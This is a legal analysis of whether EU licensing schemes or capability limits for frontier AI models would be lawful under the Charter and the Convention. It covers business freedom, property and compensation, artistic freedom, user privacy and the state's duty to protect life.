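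A Greek case shows how such a challenge can succeed. Greek law required employers to notify the authorities of planned mass redundancies, which a minister could then forbid after considering labour market conditions, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy. AGET Iraklis, a cement maker controlled by the French group Lafarge, complained that the authorities systematically forbade such redundancies.

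In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the Court of Justice accepted that a state may in principle require employers to get authorisation before making redundancies. The scheme did not affect the essence of the freedom to conduct a business, because it regulated redundancies without ruling them out altogether. But the Court rejected all three criteria for the minister's decision. One was protecting the national economy, a purely economic aim that cannot justify restricting a treaty freedom. The other two could serve the legitimate aim of protecting workers, but they were so general that employers could not tell when the minister would use the power. The minister had to give reasons and employers could go to court, but this did not solve the problem because the judges had no precise criteria to apply either.

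The vagueness of "acceptable risk" would therefore be a problem under Article 16 as well. Tests published before the developer applied would probably solve it. If the Office invented them while examining the application, the developer would have a good case. A licence meant to hold back American competitors would rely on the kind of aim that the Court rejected outright.

A capability limit raises a harder question about the essence of the right. The Greek scheme left that essence intact because employers could still make redundancies, whereas a capability limit rules out certain models completely. Judges would probably still find the essence intact, following *Sky Österreich*, because the company could go on selling less capable models. That would be little help to a laboratory whose only business was building the most capable model in the world, but the Charter protects the freedom to do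 business in general rather than a particular business plan.

### A weak right, or a growing one?

Scholars disagree about the strength of Article 16. The title of a 2014 paper by Groussot, Pétursson and Pierce, *Weak Right, Strong Court*, calls it a weak right, which fits the football case well. A commentary on that judgment, *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information for free*, notes that it differs remarkably from the case law of the German and Austrian constitutional courts, which had both found it disproportionate to give broadcasters short extracts for free.

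Others think the right is growing, though they don't all welcome it. Usai, in *The Freedom to Conduct a Business in the EU*, thinks Article 16 could advance European economic, social and political integration. *Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour law* calls the Greek judgment "irretrievably bourgeois" and says it follows a neoliberal path that threatens workers' protection against dismissal. Neves (2023), in *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, denies that Article 16 is a "diminished" right and complains that writers on AI treat companies as threats and forget that companies have fundamental rights too. In her view, AI may well need regulation, but urgency alone doesn't justify a disproportionate rule.

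The best evidence that protection of the freedom to conduct a business has grown is *Alemo-Herron* (2013), decided six months after the football case. A private British company had taken over public-sector workers and was bound by pay agreements negotiated in a body it could not join. The Court of Justice said that being bound in this way could affect the very essence of the company's freedom to conduct a business.

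But both judgments that companies won concerned national labour rules. One company won because it had no say in the negotiations, and the other because it could not foresee what the minister would do. Neither judgment suggests that business interests outweigh a serious threat to life. Article 16 seems to have developed mainly as a protection against arbitrary procedures. That protection is useful to AI developers because licensing is a procedure.

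### What a licensing scheme needs

The Court of Justice has set rules for licences in cases about the free movement of goods and services. Spain once required digital television decoders to undergo a technical inspection and be entered in an official register before companies could sell them. *Decision on the Regulation of Conditional Access Services for Digital Television* (Pérez Gómez, 2002) describes how the satellite company Canal Satélite Digital challenged the scheme. The Court held that prior authorisation is necessary only where a later check would come too late to be effective. It also held that authorities may not repeat essentially the same checks a company has already undergone elsewhere, and that the procedure must not be so slow or expensive that companies give up their plans.

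Spain also required permission to run regular ferries to its islands. In *Analir and Others v Administración General del Estado* (2001), the Court of Justice held that the criteria for granting permission must be objective, non-discriminatory and known to companies in advance, so that officials cannot use their discretion arbitrarily. Anyone affected must have a legal remedy. The state must also show that a milder system, such as letting companies start operating and declare it afterwards, would not work as well.

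The EU's Services Directive of 2006 turned such requirements into legislation. Its section *Authorisations* lets a member state require permission for a service only if the scheme does not discriminate, an overriding public interest justifies it, and no less restrictive measure would work, "in particular" because a later inspection would come too late. Authorities must decide within a period fixed and published in advance, which they may extend once. If they miss the deadline, the applicant may treat the licence as granted, unless an overriding public interest justifies a different rule. A government would surely claim that exception for AI, because a missed deadline could otherwise let a dangerous model onto the market.

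Whether a later inspection would come too late depends on the model and how the developer offers it. It plainly would if the developer publishes the weights. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off, so a later inspection might suffice for harms that build up slowly, such as bad advice or subtle discrimination. It would not suffice if the model could help a customer break into a power company on the day of its release. A training licence needs a different justification, such as the risk that somebody steals the model or that it escapes before anyone has tested it.

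A member state that wanted its own licence would also have to comply with Article 4 of the E-Commerce Directive (2000), which forbids member states to require prior authorisation for providers of information society services. These include most services that people order and receive online. Schemes that don't specifically target such services are exempt. A national licence for releasing chatbots would probably conflict with this ban, but a national training licence might not, because training a model is not in itself a service to a customer.

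### Which of these rules bind the EU legislature?

Neither directive limits the EU legislature, because both address the member states and a later EU regulation could depart from them. Even for a national licence, the authorisation rules in the Services Directive do not apply to matters that other EU laws already govern, which might include much of what the AI Act covers.

The treaty rules on free movement bind the EU institutions, but judges apply them less strictly to the EU than to member states. The best precedent for an EU release licence comes from a dispute over a directive that, from August 2005, banned food supplements containing any vitamin or mineral substance not on an approved list. Manufacturers objected that they had sold many of these products legally for years and that nobody had shown them to be dangerous.

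In *Alliance for Natural Health* (2005), the Court of Justice upheld the ban because the legislature had broad discretion and the ban was not manifestly inappropriate. The precautionary principle allows protective measures while the science is uncertain, so the EU could limit the market to substances on which scientists had enough data for a favourable opinion. A list of forbidden substances might not protect health as well, because a new substance would be legal until somebody had studied it. The same argument applies almost unchanged to AI, since each new frontier model is untested.

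The Court also required a ban on everything unapproved to come with an approval procedure, laid down in a binding act, that can be completed within a reasonable time. The authorities may refuse approval only after a full assessment of the risk, based on the most reliable scientific data available, and the applicant must be able to challenge the refusal in court. If the legislature lets the Commission change the list, it must define that power clearly and tie it to objective criteria. The Court thought time limits for the early stages of an application would have been "desirable", but it did not strike the directive down for lacking them.

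An AI developer could use the requirement of a full assessment to argue that the Office cannot refuse a licence merely because the science of testing is immature. Toxicologists broadly agree on how to test a mineral, but researchers have no agreed test that shows a frontier model to be safe. The Commission would answer that the precautionary principle exists precisely for uncertainty of this kind. The judgment on vitamins partly supports both sides, but the Commission has the stronger argument as long as the Office examines the evidence seriously and explains what is missing.

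| Requirement | Licence created by a member state | Licence created by the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria known in advance | Required by *Analir* and the Services Directive | Required by legal certainty; any power given to the Commission needs objective criteria |
| No discrimination | Required | Required by the general principle of equal treatment |
| Time limit | A fixed, published period for services; silence normally means consent | A reasonable time; no fixed period and no consent by silence |
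| Reasons and judicial review | Required | Required |
| Later inspection would come too late | An express condition | Only part of the test of necessity, which judges apply leniently |

Unlike the ban on unapproved vitamins, a capability limit offers no approval procedure. If the limit lasted for years, a developer could argue that it lacked the safeguard that made the vitamin ban acceptable. That argument would be weaker against a short pause that the legislature used to develop the tests a licence would need.

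### Chips, weights, secrets and licences as property

Article 17(1) of the Charter lets the state take a person's possessions only in the public interest, under conditions laid down by law, and "subject to fair compensation being paid in good time for their loss". It also lets the law regulate how people use their property, as far as the general interest requires. Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention also distinguishes taking property from controlling its use, but it does not mention compensation, which the Strasbourg court added in its case law.

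Chips and data centres are ordinary property. A training licence requirement restricts one use of them, but the owner keeps them and may still sell the chips, rent them out or use them for smaller models.

It is less clear that the right to property covers a model's weights. Article 17(2) protects intellectual property, but it's doubtful that copyright covers numbers that a training process produced and no human chose. A developer has a stronger case that its unpublished weights are a trade secret. EU law protects trade secrets against theft and unlawful disclosure, but not against a competitor's independent discovery. A court would probably accept that secret weights are a possession, given what companies pay to produce and guard them.

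Licensing also affects trade secrets, because an applicant has to show the regulator how its model works. The information can remain secret if officials must keep it confidential. A duty to publish the training method would permanently end its secrecy and would need a much stronger justification. Amazon's case suggests that courts tolerate a good deal of disclosure. The Court of Justice of the European Union lists the protection of confidential information among Amazon's complaints, all of which failed.

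The right to property does not protect hopes of future profit. In the vitamins case, the Court said that a company does not own its market share, which is only "a momentary economic position", and cannot expect the law to stay as it is. In *Sky Österreich*, it held that Article 17 covers rights with an asset value that give the holder an established legal position, but not mere commercial opportunities. Sky's exclusive rights had an asset value, but they gave Sky no established right to charge more, because the directive was already in force when Sky signed the contract.

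Sky had asked whether the limit on its property was lawful, and the Court used that limit to show that there was no property. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Events of high interest, exclusive broadcasting rights and freedom of information* (2013) calls this "a kind of logical inversion". The criticism is convincing, because on the Court's reasoning a legislature could remove almost any right from protection by limiting it in advance. But the reasoning is still a problem for AI developers, because a company that orders chips after a licensing law has entered into force would own the chips but could hardly claim a right to train an unlicensed model on them.

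### When is compensation due?

A licence already granted can count as property too. In *Tre Traktörer v Sweden* (1989), Swedish authorities had revoked a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol because of irregularities in its alcohol sales records, and the restaurant closed. The Strasbourg court held that the company's economic interests in running the restaurant were possessions, because the business and its goodwill depended on the licence. It treated the revocation as a control of use rather than a deprivation, since the company kept its lease and equipment. The court accepted that the burden was heavy, but found that Sweden had a wide margin of appreciation in alcohol policy and had struck a fair balance. The company won only on its separate complaint that no court could review the decision.

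Whether a state must compensate an owner depends largely on whether it deprives them of their property or only controls its use. When a state deprives an owner of property, the Strasbourg court normally requires compensation reasonably related to the property's value, though not always the full market price. If the state only controls its use, compensation is just one factor in whether the measure strikes a fair balance, and owners often get none. The Court of Justice took a similar view in *Sātiņi-S* (2022), where a Latvian company could not plant cranberries on peat bogs it owned in a protected nature area. The Court held that this restricted the use of the land and that Article 17 did not require compensation in every such case.

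Courts make an exception for destroying dangerous things, which they do not treat as a deprivation even though destruction looks like the clearest kind of deprivation. In *Handyside*, the British authorities had also destroyed copies of the schoolbook, and the Strasbourg court treated this as a control of use. It relied on a principle common to European countries that the state may confiscate and destroy items lawfully judged illegal and dangerous. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the Court of Justice accepted that Scottish fish farmers, who could still use their farms, had to destroy stock without compensation because of an infectious disease.

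Compensation for a lawful restriction differs from damages for an unlawful one. Canal Satélite Digital received €26.4 million from the Spanish state for losses caused by the registration scheme, according to Brokelmann and Martínez Lage (2004). To win damages from the EU, a company must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, which is hard where the legislature had broad discretion. In *FIAMM* (2008), the Court of Justice refused to hold the EU liable for lawful legislation, however much it costs a particular company. A developer can therefore get compensation for a lawful capability limit only if the law itself provides it, or if judges are convinced that the limit would be disproportionate without it.

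### An example with €2 billion at stake

Suppose a firm has spent €1.5 billion on a data centre in the EU and €500 million on a training run. The run is nearly finished when a new EU law bans training runs above a certain size. The firm had hoped to earn €3 billion from the model.

The firm may rent out the data centre for permitted work, but the centre is worth only €1.1 billion without the large training runs. A saved version of the model from earlier in the run falls within the limit and is worth €100 million. On these assumptions, the firm loses €400 million on the data centre and €400 million on the run, or 40% of its investment. The €3 billion does not count as a loss, because the firm only hoped for it.

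Judges would most likely call this a control of use, since the firm keeps everything it owns and can still earn money with most of it. They would then ask whether the burden was fair. The firm's best argument is timing. If it committed the money before anyone had proposed a limit, and the law took effect overnight, it could not have avoided the large cost. The legislature could answer that the dangers of frontier AI were widely known and that investors in a risky technology should expect regulation. This answer is stronger for money spent in 2026 than in 2022.

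Letting firms finish the runs they have started could remove most of the unfairness, but it would defeat the purpose of the law if the unfinished model is the one that people fear. Paying part of the firm's costs would protect the public and share the burden, and €400 million for the abandoned run is a small sum compared with the damage the law is meant to prevent. European courts are unlikely to require such a payment, but offering it would make the law considerably harder to challenge.

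If the legislature had chosen a licence instead of a limit, the firm could have lost its money in other ways:

| Measure | What the firm loses | Likely treatment | Prospects of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Office refuses to license the finished model | Sales of a model that cost €500 million | A restriction of business; possibly none of property | Very poor, unless the refusal was unlawful |
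| The Office withdraws a licence after a year of sales | Customers, goodwill and future sales | Control of use | Poor if the firm broke the conditions; better if it did nothing wrong |
| The Office orders the firm to delete the weights | The model itself, permanently | Deprivation in effect, but perhaps control of use if the model is dangerous | Depends on the proof of danger |
| A public authority takes over the data centre | €1.5 billion in buildings and chips | Deprivation | Very good |

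The refused applicant has the weakest claim to compensation. It never had a licence, so it never had an established right to sell, and it knew when it trained the model that the Office might refuse the licence. It can still complain under Article 16 about vague criteria or delay.

A firm whose licence is withdrawn can rely on *Tre Traktörer* to show that it had property, but the judgment also shows how it could lose. The reason for the withdrawal matters a great deal. In *Megadat.com v Moldova* (2008), the Strasbourg court found a violation when the regulator shut down the country's largest internet provider for not reporting a change of address. A firm that hid bad test results would get no such sympathy. The case is harder if the firm met every condition and lost its licence because researchers discovered a new danger. The makers of bee-harming pesticides were in a comparable position when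 the EU restricted products it had earlier approved, and they lost. An AI firm's claim would be even weaker if its licence stated from the start that new evidence could end it.

An order to delete the weights is the most drastic measure because the firm cannot get them back if the regulator turns out to be wrong. The firm would call the order a deprivation and ask for at least the €500 million it spent. The Office would cite *Handyside* and *Booker Aquaculture* to argue that owners are not entitled to compensation for losing dangerous things, but it would have to show that these particular weights are dangerous. Weights in secure storage harm nobody unless someone steals or runs them, whereas the diseased fish in *Booker Aquaculture* could infect other farms from their tanks. The firm could therefore offer to keep the weights offline under official supervision, and the Office would have to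 explain why this was not safe enough. It might be able to do so if hackers or a foreign state were trying to steal the model.

### Small developers and the advantage of being first

Among start-ups, a frontier licence would burden only the few that try to catch up with the leaders. If an application costs €5 million in tests, lawyers and staff time, it adds 1% to the cost of a €500 million training run but 10% to that of a €50 million run. Waiting for approval also hurts newcomers more, because an established company can earn money from its existing models while the regulator reviews its application. If the computation threshold stays fixed, cheaper chips will gradually allow smaller firms to reach it, and they will then need a licence too.

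These effects worry people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Neves argues that protecting business freedom includes protecting small companies from dominant ones. She credits the EU legislature with taking account of small firms and start-ups in its AI rules, but finds some provisions too rigid. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the reform of June 2026 mostly postponed the problem. That reform moved the deadline for many such systems from August 2026 to December 2027, which helps small firms but doesn't reduce what they will eventually have to do.

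Article 16 gives newcomers limited help. The manufacturers in the vitamins case also complained about heavy financial and administrative burdens. The Court said that such complaints could support a challenge to an individual refusal but did not make the approval procedure unlawful. It also rejected their complaint of unequal treatment, because substances that scientists have evaluated are not in the same situation as substances they have not evaluated. By that reasoning, a company with a licensed model may lawfully go on selling it while a competitor waits for a licence. If the licence is national, the newcomer could rely on the Services Directive, which prohibits fees that exceed the cost of the procedure.

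A newcomer has a better argument against the licence requirement if the law exempts models already on the market. Austria required permission to open a new outpatient dental clinic but not a group practice, although both offered patients generally the same treatment. The Court of Justice found that the scheme did not pursue its aims consistently, according to the summary in the legal database Lexploria. If a new model needs a licence because it can help an attacker write malicious software, an older model with the same ability is just as dangerous. The legislature could give existing models a few months to qualify, but a permanent exemption would be hard to justify as a safety measure and would give incumbents a lasting advantage even though their models had not passed a safety test.

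A capability limit affects competition less predictably. It stops the leaders from moving ahead, so rivals below the limit can catch up, and customers may have more suppliers of equally capable models. But if the limit exempts models that already exceed it, their owners keep a product that nobody else is allowed to build. A rival could then argue that the limit discriminates, and the legislature would have to make the existing models comply or show why they are safer than a new one.

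## What would artists and ordinary users lose?

Developers' losses under a licence are mostly financial, while users lose access to models or some privacy. If the regulator refuses a model, artists lose a tool and other people lose a source of information. If the regulator allows the model on condition that the developer checks who its customers are and what they ask, users lose some privacy.

### How European law protects art

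Article 13 of the Charter protects freedom of the arts as a separate right, though according to Eurac Research it has hardly played a role in court. The Convention does not mention art, so the Strasbourg court protects it as a form of expression.

The leading case began in 1981, when the painter Josef Felix Müller painted three pictures for an exhibition in Fribourg, Switzerland. The authorities seized them as obscene, and a court fined Müller and the nine organisers 300 francs each. In *Müller and Others v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that all ten had exercised their freedom of expression, Müller by painting and exhibiting the pictures and the organisers by giving him the opportunity. They still lost, because the judges left questions of morals largely to the Swiss authorities and the exhibition had been open to people of any age.

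In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the Austrian government argued that Article 10 protects only artists who want to contribute to a political or cultural debate. An artists' association in Vienna had exhibited Otto Mühl's painting of politicians, a cardinal and Mother Teresa in sexual positions, and a member of parliament had obtained an injunction against showing it again. The court treated the painting as satire, said that judges must examine any interference with satire "with particular care", and found that the injunction violated Article 10.

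*Artistic expression* (2025), a guide by the Strasbourg court's Registry, notes that the judges have never defined art and have left open whether it deserves more protection than other expression. The court would therefore readily consider an artistic objection to AI licensing, but would not automatically give it more weight than other objections based on free expression.

### Does the right cover an artist's tools?

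Müller and Mühl had finished their works before anyone objected, but an AI licence would affect artists earlier, by taking away something they work with. The closest authority is *Pelham* (2019), in which two musicians had copied a two-second rhythm sequence from the German band Kraftwerk. The Court of Justice held that this technique, called sampling, is a form of artistic expression under Article 13. It also took Kraftwerk's property into account, and held that the band could forbid the use of even a very short sample unless the musicians had altered it beyond recognition.

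The same dispute led to a second judgment in April 2026, on copyright law's exception for pastiche. According to the press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), the exception is meant to keep a fair balance between copyright and freedom of the arts. The law firm De Bandt reports that the Court repeated what it had said about sampling.

Protecting a technique does not necessarily protect every tool used for it. Nobody had banned the sampler, and a musician's right to sample does not oblige the state to let a particular manufacturer sell one. But a ban on every sampler would in effect restrict sampling itself. EU law already bans lead white, a traditional paint, because lead is poisonous, although member states may permit it for restoring works of art. Painters lose fairly little because they can use titanium white instead. Judges would probably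 see the loss of a tool as a serious restriction of art only if artists could not do the same kind of work without it.

Suppose a director in Lisbon makes scenes with a general-purpose model that also generates video, and the AI Office refuses to license the next version. Film-makers had a similar experience in March 2026, when OpenAI announced the end of its video generator Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). They had no Charter claim, because the decision was made by a company, not a public authority.

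In Domus' *Sora’s shutdown shows we no longer own our creative tools* (2026), an artist describes the "permanent precariousness" of having to keep moving from one platform to the next. This is a real loss, but artists can usually find another platform. Sora already had many competitors when it went on general release, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*.

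A court would count those alternatives against the director. In *Sinkova* (2018), a woman had fried eggs over the flame of a Ukrainian war memorial as a protest, and the Strasbourg judges held it against her that she had other suitable ways to express her views. *Pryanishnikov* (2019) helps the director more. Russia had refused a film reproduction licence to a distributor of pornographic films, and the court found a violation because age limits could have protected minors. The director could likewise ask why the AI Office did not license the video functions and block the dangerous ones.

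**An artist who fine-tunes open weights.** An illustrator downloads a finished image model, fine-tunes it by continuing its training on a small set of her own drawings, and exhibits what it produces. Her claim is stronger than the director's because she works by changing somebody else's material, like the musicians in *Pelham*, and a model on a company's server seldom gives her the same control. An open-weights ban could therefore take away a way of working as well as a product.

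How much the artist loses depends on how the ban is drafted. If it covered only models that can attack computer networks, she could still use almost every image model. If it depended on size alone, the state would have to explain why a large model that only makes pictures is dangerous. In either case, she keeps the files she already has. Publishing her own version of a model would be harder to defend than exhibiting the pictures, because under *Müller* an artist's duties depend on "the means he uses".

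A laboratory might claim that its frontier model is an artwork, and a court with no definition of art to apply might well accept the claim. In a separate opinion in the same case, Judge De Meyer (1988) wrote that "Art, or what claims to be art" certainly falls within freedom of expression. But the laboratory would gain very little, because calling a model art doesn't make it less dangerous. A sculptor who works with live explosives still needs a permit for them, and a laboratory would still need a licence for a model that can break into a hospital's network.

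The Swiss judges in Müller's case reached a compromise that might suit such a model. The law required them to destroy obscene objects, but they sent the paintings to a museum, which could show them only to a few serious specialists. A regulator could likewise let the laboratory exhibit its model under supervision without releasing it.

### One model among many

Users who make no art can invoke their right to receive information. Two cases brought by the same man show when the Strasbourg court will hear their complaints.

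In 2009 Turkey blocked the websites Myspace and Last.fm for breaching copyright. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor who used both, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Akdeniz v. Turkey* (2014), the court held that he did not qualify as a victim, because he had lost only one of many ways to listen to music. He had not claimed that the sites carried information of particular interest to him.

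The second case began in May 2008, when a court in Ankara blocked all of YouTube over ten videos it considered insulting to Atatürk's memory. The block lasted until October 2010. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let Akdeniz and two other law academics complain, although the order had not been aimed at them. All three had accounts and used the site actively in their work, and much of what they found there was hard to get elsewhere. The European Court called YouTube "a unique platform" and accepted that they had no alternative.

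*Cengiz* is a better guide to who may complain than to how much weight the complaint carries. Turkey lost because its law did not allow anyone to block an entire site, so the judges did not consider whether the block was necessary. A licence with a clear basis in statute would not fail on that ground.

Most users of a model that was refused a licence would be in the position of the music listener. Someone who uses a chatbot to summarise reports can switch to another one in an afternoon. Unlike the YouTube users, they also could not have been active users, because the model would never have been released. If the authorities recalled a model after a year, its users would find it easier to show what they had lost.

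A few users could show that no substitute exists. For example, the recalled model might be the only one that describes live video well enough for a blind woman to follow her town council's meetings. Her complaint would resemble *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi* (2008), about an Iraqi family in Sweden who lost their flat because they would not take down a satellite dish. The Strasbourg court found a violation, partly because the family had no comparable way to watch programmes in Arabic and Farsi. The blind woman's interest in local politics would strengthen her case. She might still lose if the model was dangerous enough, but the regulator would have to explain why it could not keep that one function available.

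The regulator partly determines whether substitutes exist. If it refuses ten similar models one after another, it can say each time that others remain, until none do. A court should therefore consider the earlier refusals too. Under a capability limit, nobody may offer the missing ability, so users cannot switch to another model that has it. But they keep everything they had before, and neither European court seems to have recognised a right to better technology than people already have.

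### What a licence may record about its users

A regulator reluctant to refuse to license a model can attach conditions instead, such as requiring the developer to check users' identities, log what they do and report suspicious behaviour. The developer would find these conditions milder than a refusal, but users might find them worse, because they affect everyone who uses the model, including the great majority who never ask anything dangerous.

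Article 7 of the Charter protects private life and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice applied both to the directive that made telecoms companies keep records, for six months to two years, of who contacted whom, when and from where. Ordinary users could easily bring the issue to court. An Irish campaign group sued as the owner of a mobile phone, and in Austria more than 11,000 people sued.

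The Court held that storing the data in itself interfered with privacy, even if the data were not sensitive and nobody suffered any inconvenience. Letting the authorities see the data was a further interference. The Court said that the legislature's discretion in such cases depends on the area of law, the nature of the right, and the seriousness and aim of the interference. Because the right was important and the interference wide, the review had to be strict, so the EU could restrict privacy only as far as "strictly necessary" and under clear and precise rules.

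The Court accepted that the records helped the police, even though criminals could communicate anonymously in other ways. It struck down the directive because it was too broad and lacked safeguards. The directive covered people with no link to crime and made no exception for professional secrecy. No court or independent body had to approve the authorities' access, and the companies did not have to keep the data inside the EU.

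The legal scholar Steve Peers (2014) noticed that the Court did not expressly consider the aim when it decided how strict to be. A government could therefore argue for gentler review when the aim is to prevent mass deaths. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) gives this argument some support. There the Court allowed states to order general storage of traffic and location data for a limited time if they face a serious national security threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A state that could name a specific danger from a specific type of model might meet that test, but a general worry about AI would not.

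| Licence condition | What it reveals | Likely view of a court |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check for new accounts | Who uses the model | A modest interference. In *Breyer* (2020), the Strasbourg court let Germany require the registration of people who buy prepaid SIM cards |
| Logs of when and how much each person uses the model | Habits | Close to *Digital Rights Ireland* if the logs cover everyone |
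| Storage of questions and answers | Illnesses, beliefs, unfinished work | Very serious, and worse still if the authorities have general access |
| Reports to the police | A suspicion about a named person | Acceptable only with narrow criteria and a human check |

Stored questions are the most troubling of these. The telecoms directive left the essence of privacy intact because it excluded content, but a chatbot's log is mostly content. Article 7 protects private life as well as communications, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell their families. A government might still object that a person who types to a machine is not communicating with anybody, but that objection is weak because it does not address private life.

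Reporting can also deter artists. A crime novelist may stop asking how a poisoner would avoid detection if her questions could lead to a police visit. The Court of Justice raised a similar concern in *Digital Rights Ireland*, saying that storing data might influence how people use their phones and the internet, and so affect their freedom of expression.

A ban on open weights would also reduce privacy, though less obviously. People can run an open model on their own computers without sending anything to a company, and a ban would push them towards servers that keep logs. The safest design would limit identity checks and logs to a model's dangerous functions, such as help with designing viruses, and require a judge's approval before the authorities see any of the data.

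### Benefits that arrive late

Critics of licensing may say that patients would lose the most. If a model would bring forward a cancer drug by six months, delaying the model by six months could mean the deaths of everyone the drug would have saved in that time. The Charter protects life in Article 2 and access to health care in Article 35. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which all EU states have ratified, also recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress.

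The Charter gives no general right to a product that the authorities have not yet permitted. Article 13 protects researchers from constraint but gives no one else a right to their results. The Charter's drafters could have written it differently. Article 73 of the Polish constitution, which is older than the Charter and appears in FRA's list of national provisions, guarantees the freedom "to enjoy the products of culture".

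*Hristozov* (2012) shows how far this reply goes. Bulgarian cancer patients whose ordinary treatment had failed wanted an experimental product that no country had authorised. Bulgaria refused, and the Strasbourg court found no violation, though the judges split four to three on the right to private life. Patients who objected to AI licensing would have a weaker case, because they could not name the drug the model would have found.

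But delayed benefits would still matter in the balancing step, even if nobody has a right to them. If a court counts the uncertain deaths a licence may prevent, it should also count those a delay may cause. This argument is strongest against a capability limit that lasts for years and weaker against a 90-day review, especially if hospitals and laboratories can use the model under supervision during the review.

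### Which of these losses would carry weight?

Privacy would probably strengthen a legal challenge the most. Judges review restrictions on privacy strictly, and users could not avoid logging by switching models if the same logs were required for every licensed model. Losing an ability that no other model offers would also count heavily, but few users could prove such a loss. The illustrator could prove it only if an open-weights ban were broad enough to cover the models she needs.

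As long as comparable models remain available, the film-maker and the ordinary chatbot user lose little. A government might therefore be tempted to grant licences to nearly every model on condition of heavy monitoring, since developers would have less reason to sue. But it would then be restricting privacy instead of business, which is harder to justify.

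## How much does preventing a catastrophe weigh in European law?

After considering what developers, researchers and users lose under a licence, a court would ask what the public gains. The government would answer that the licence helps to prevent a catastrophe, but European law has no separate category for that aim. The government would have to express it in terms that the Charter and the Convention recognise, and then show that the danger is real enough for the court to give it weight.

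### The aims a government could name

Lawmakers could cite at least four aims to justify licensing frontier AI. Article 2 of both the Charter and the Convention protects life, and Article 35 of the Charter requires a high level of health protection. In *Tsakouridis* (2010), a case about expelling a drug dealer, the Court of Justice said that public security covers threats to essential public services and "the survival of the population". The fourth aim is protecting the rights of others, including the people an engineered virus would kill.

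The EU legislature has already connected AI with these aims. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society* (Gulotta, 2026), refers to effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

Some aims justify heavier restrictions than others. In *Scotch Whisky Association* (2015), about minimum prices for alcohol, the Court of Justice said that human life and health rank first among the interests that can justify a barrier to trade. In *La Quadrature du Net* it ranked national security above the fight against serious crime, and so allowed more intrusive measures to protect it. National security there meant preventing acts that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population. An attack that cut off a country's electricity would qualify, but a steady rise in AI-assisted fraud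 would not. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, however, so an EU licence would be legally safer if it were justified on grounds of life, health and public security.

An important aim does not by itself justify restricting fundamental rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice accepted that fighting terrorism was of the utmost importance but still struck down the Data Retention Directive.

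### When a state may act and when it must

A state may restrict AI development if its aim is legitimate, it has enough evidence of danger and the measure is proportionate. It is obliged to act only if its duty to protect life requires it, and the threshold for that is considerably higher. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* examines cases in which litigants complained that the EU had been too lax. Sweden got the approval of the weedkiller paraquat annulled in 2007, but in *Blaise* (2019) the Court of Justice upheld the EU's general rules on approving pesticides.

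A government defending a licensing requirement only has to show that it was allowed to act. Its case is stronger if it can also show that it had a duty to act, because it is then protecting one fundamental right against another, and doing nothing would have been unlawful. But it must still respect other people's rights when it carries out that duty. In *Osman* (1998), a case about a British teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father, the European Court of Human Rights said that the police must protect life in ways that respect the Convention's other guarantees.

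### How the duty to protect life grew

The Strasbourg court developed the duty in cases about threats that were easy to locate. In *Öneryıldız* (2004), people had built a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. An expert report of May 1991 warned that methane in the tip could explode. It exploded in April 1993, and the sliding waste killed 39 people. The court held that the duty covers any activity in which life may be at stake, and applies all the more to inherently dangerous ones. It found that Turkey had violated the right to life because its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the people living there.

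The danger in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) was natural. In August 1999, a mudflow damaged the dam that protected the town of Tyrnauz. Within days, the director of a state institute asked the regional president for emergency repairs and an early warning system. The authorities provided neither, and new mudslides in July 2000 killed at least eight people. The European Court of Human Rights gave Russia a broad margin of appreciation because a state cannot prevent every natural disaster, but still found that it had done too little about a foreseeable and deadly risk.

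The evidence in *Tătar* (2009) was weaker. A Romanian gold plant had spilled water containing cyanide, and a man who lived nearby blamed the plant for worsening his son's asthma but could not prove the link. The court still found that Romania had failed to assess a serious risk and to inform the residents, invoking the precautionary principle. It decided the case under Article 8, which protects private life and the home and applies more readily than the right to life.

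In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four elderly women and an association with over 2,000 members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The judges said that Article 2 applies only to a "real and imminent" risk, meaning a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life that is reasonably close in place and time. They did not decide whether the risk from heatwaves met that test, and again used Article 8. According to the court's summary, *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, the Convention includes a right to effective protection by the state from serious harm caused by climate change. Switzerland lost, partly because it had never worked out how much carbon it could still emit. The court left states less discretion over whether to set adequate targets than over how to reach them.

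In *Cannavacciuolo* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights addressed scientific uncertainty under the right to life. For decades, criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste in a part of Campania where some 2.9 million people live, according to the court's press release, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025). Italy objected that nobody had proved which pollutant caused which applicant's illness, but the court did not require such proof. It found the risk imminent because the applicants had lived for years amid pollution they could not avoid. It also held that Italy could not rely on scientific uncertainty, because investigating the risk was part of its duty and a state could otherwise escape that duty by not investigating. Italian parliamentary commissions had reported rising cancer rates as early as 1996. According to ECHR Blog's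 *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), the judgment was the first in which the court found a violation of the right to life over large-scale pollution.

### Does the duty already apply to AI?

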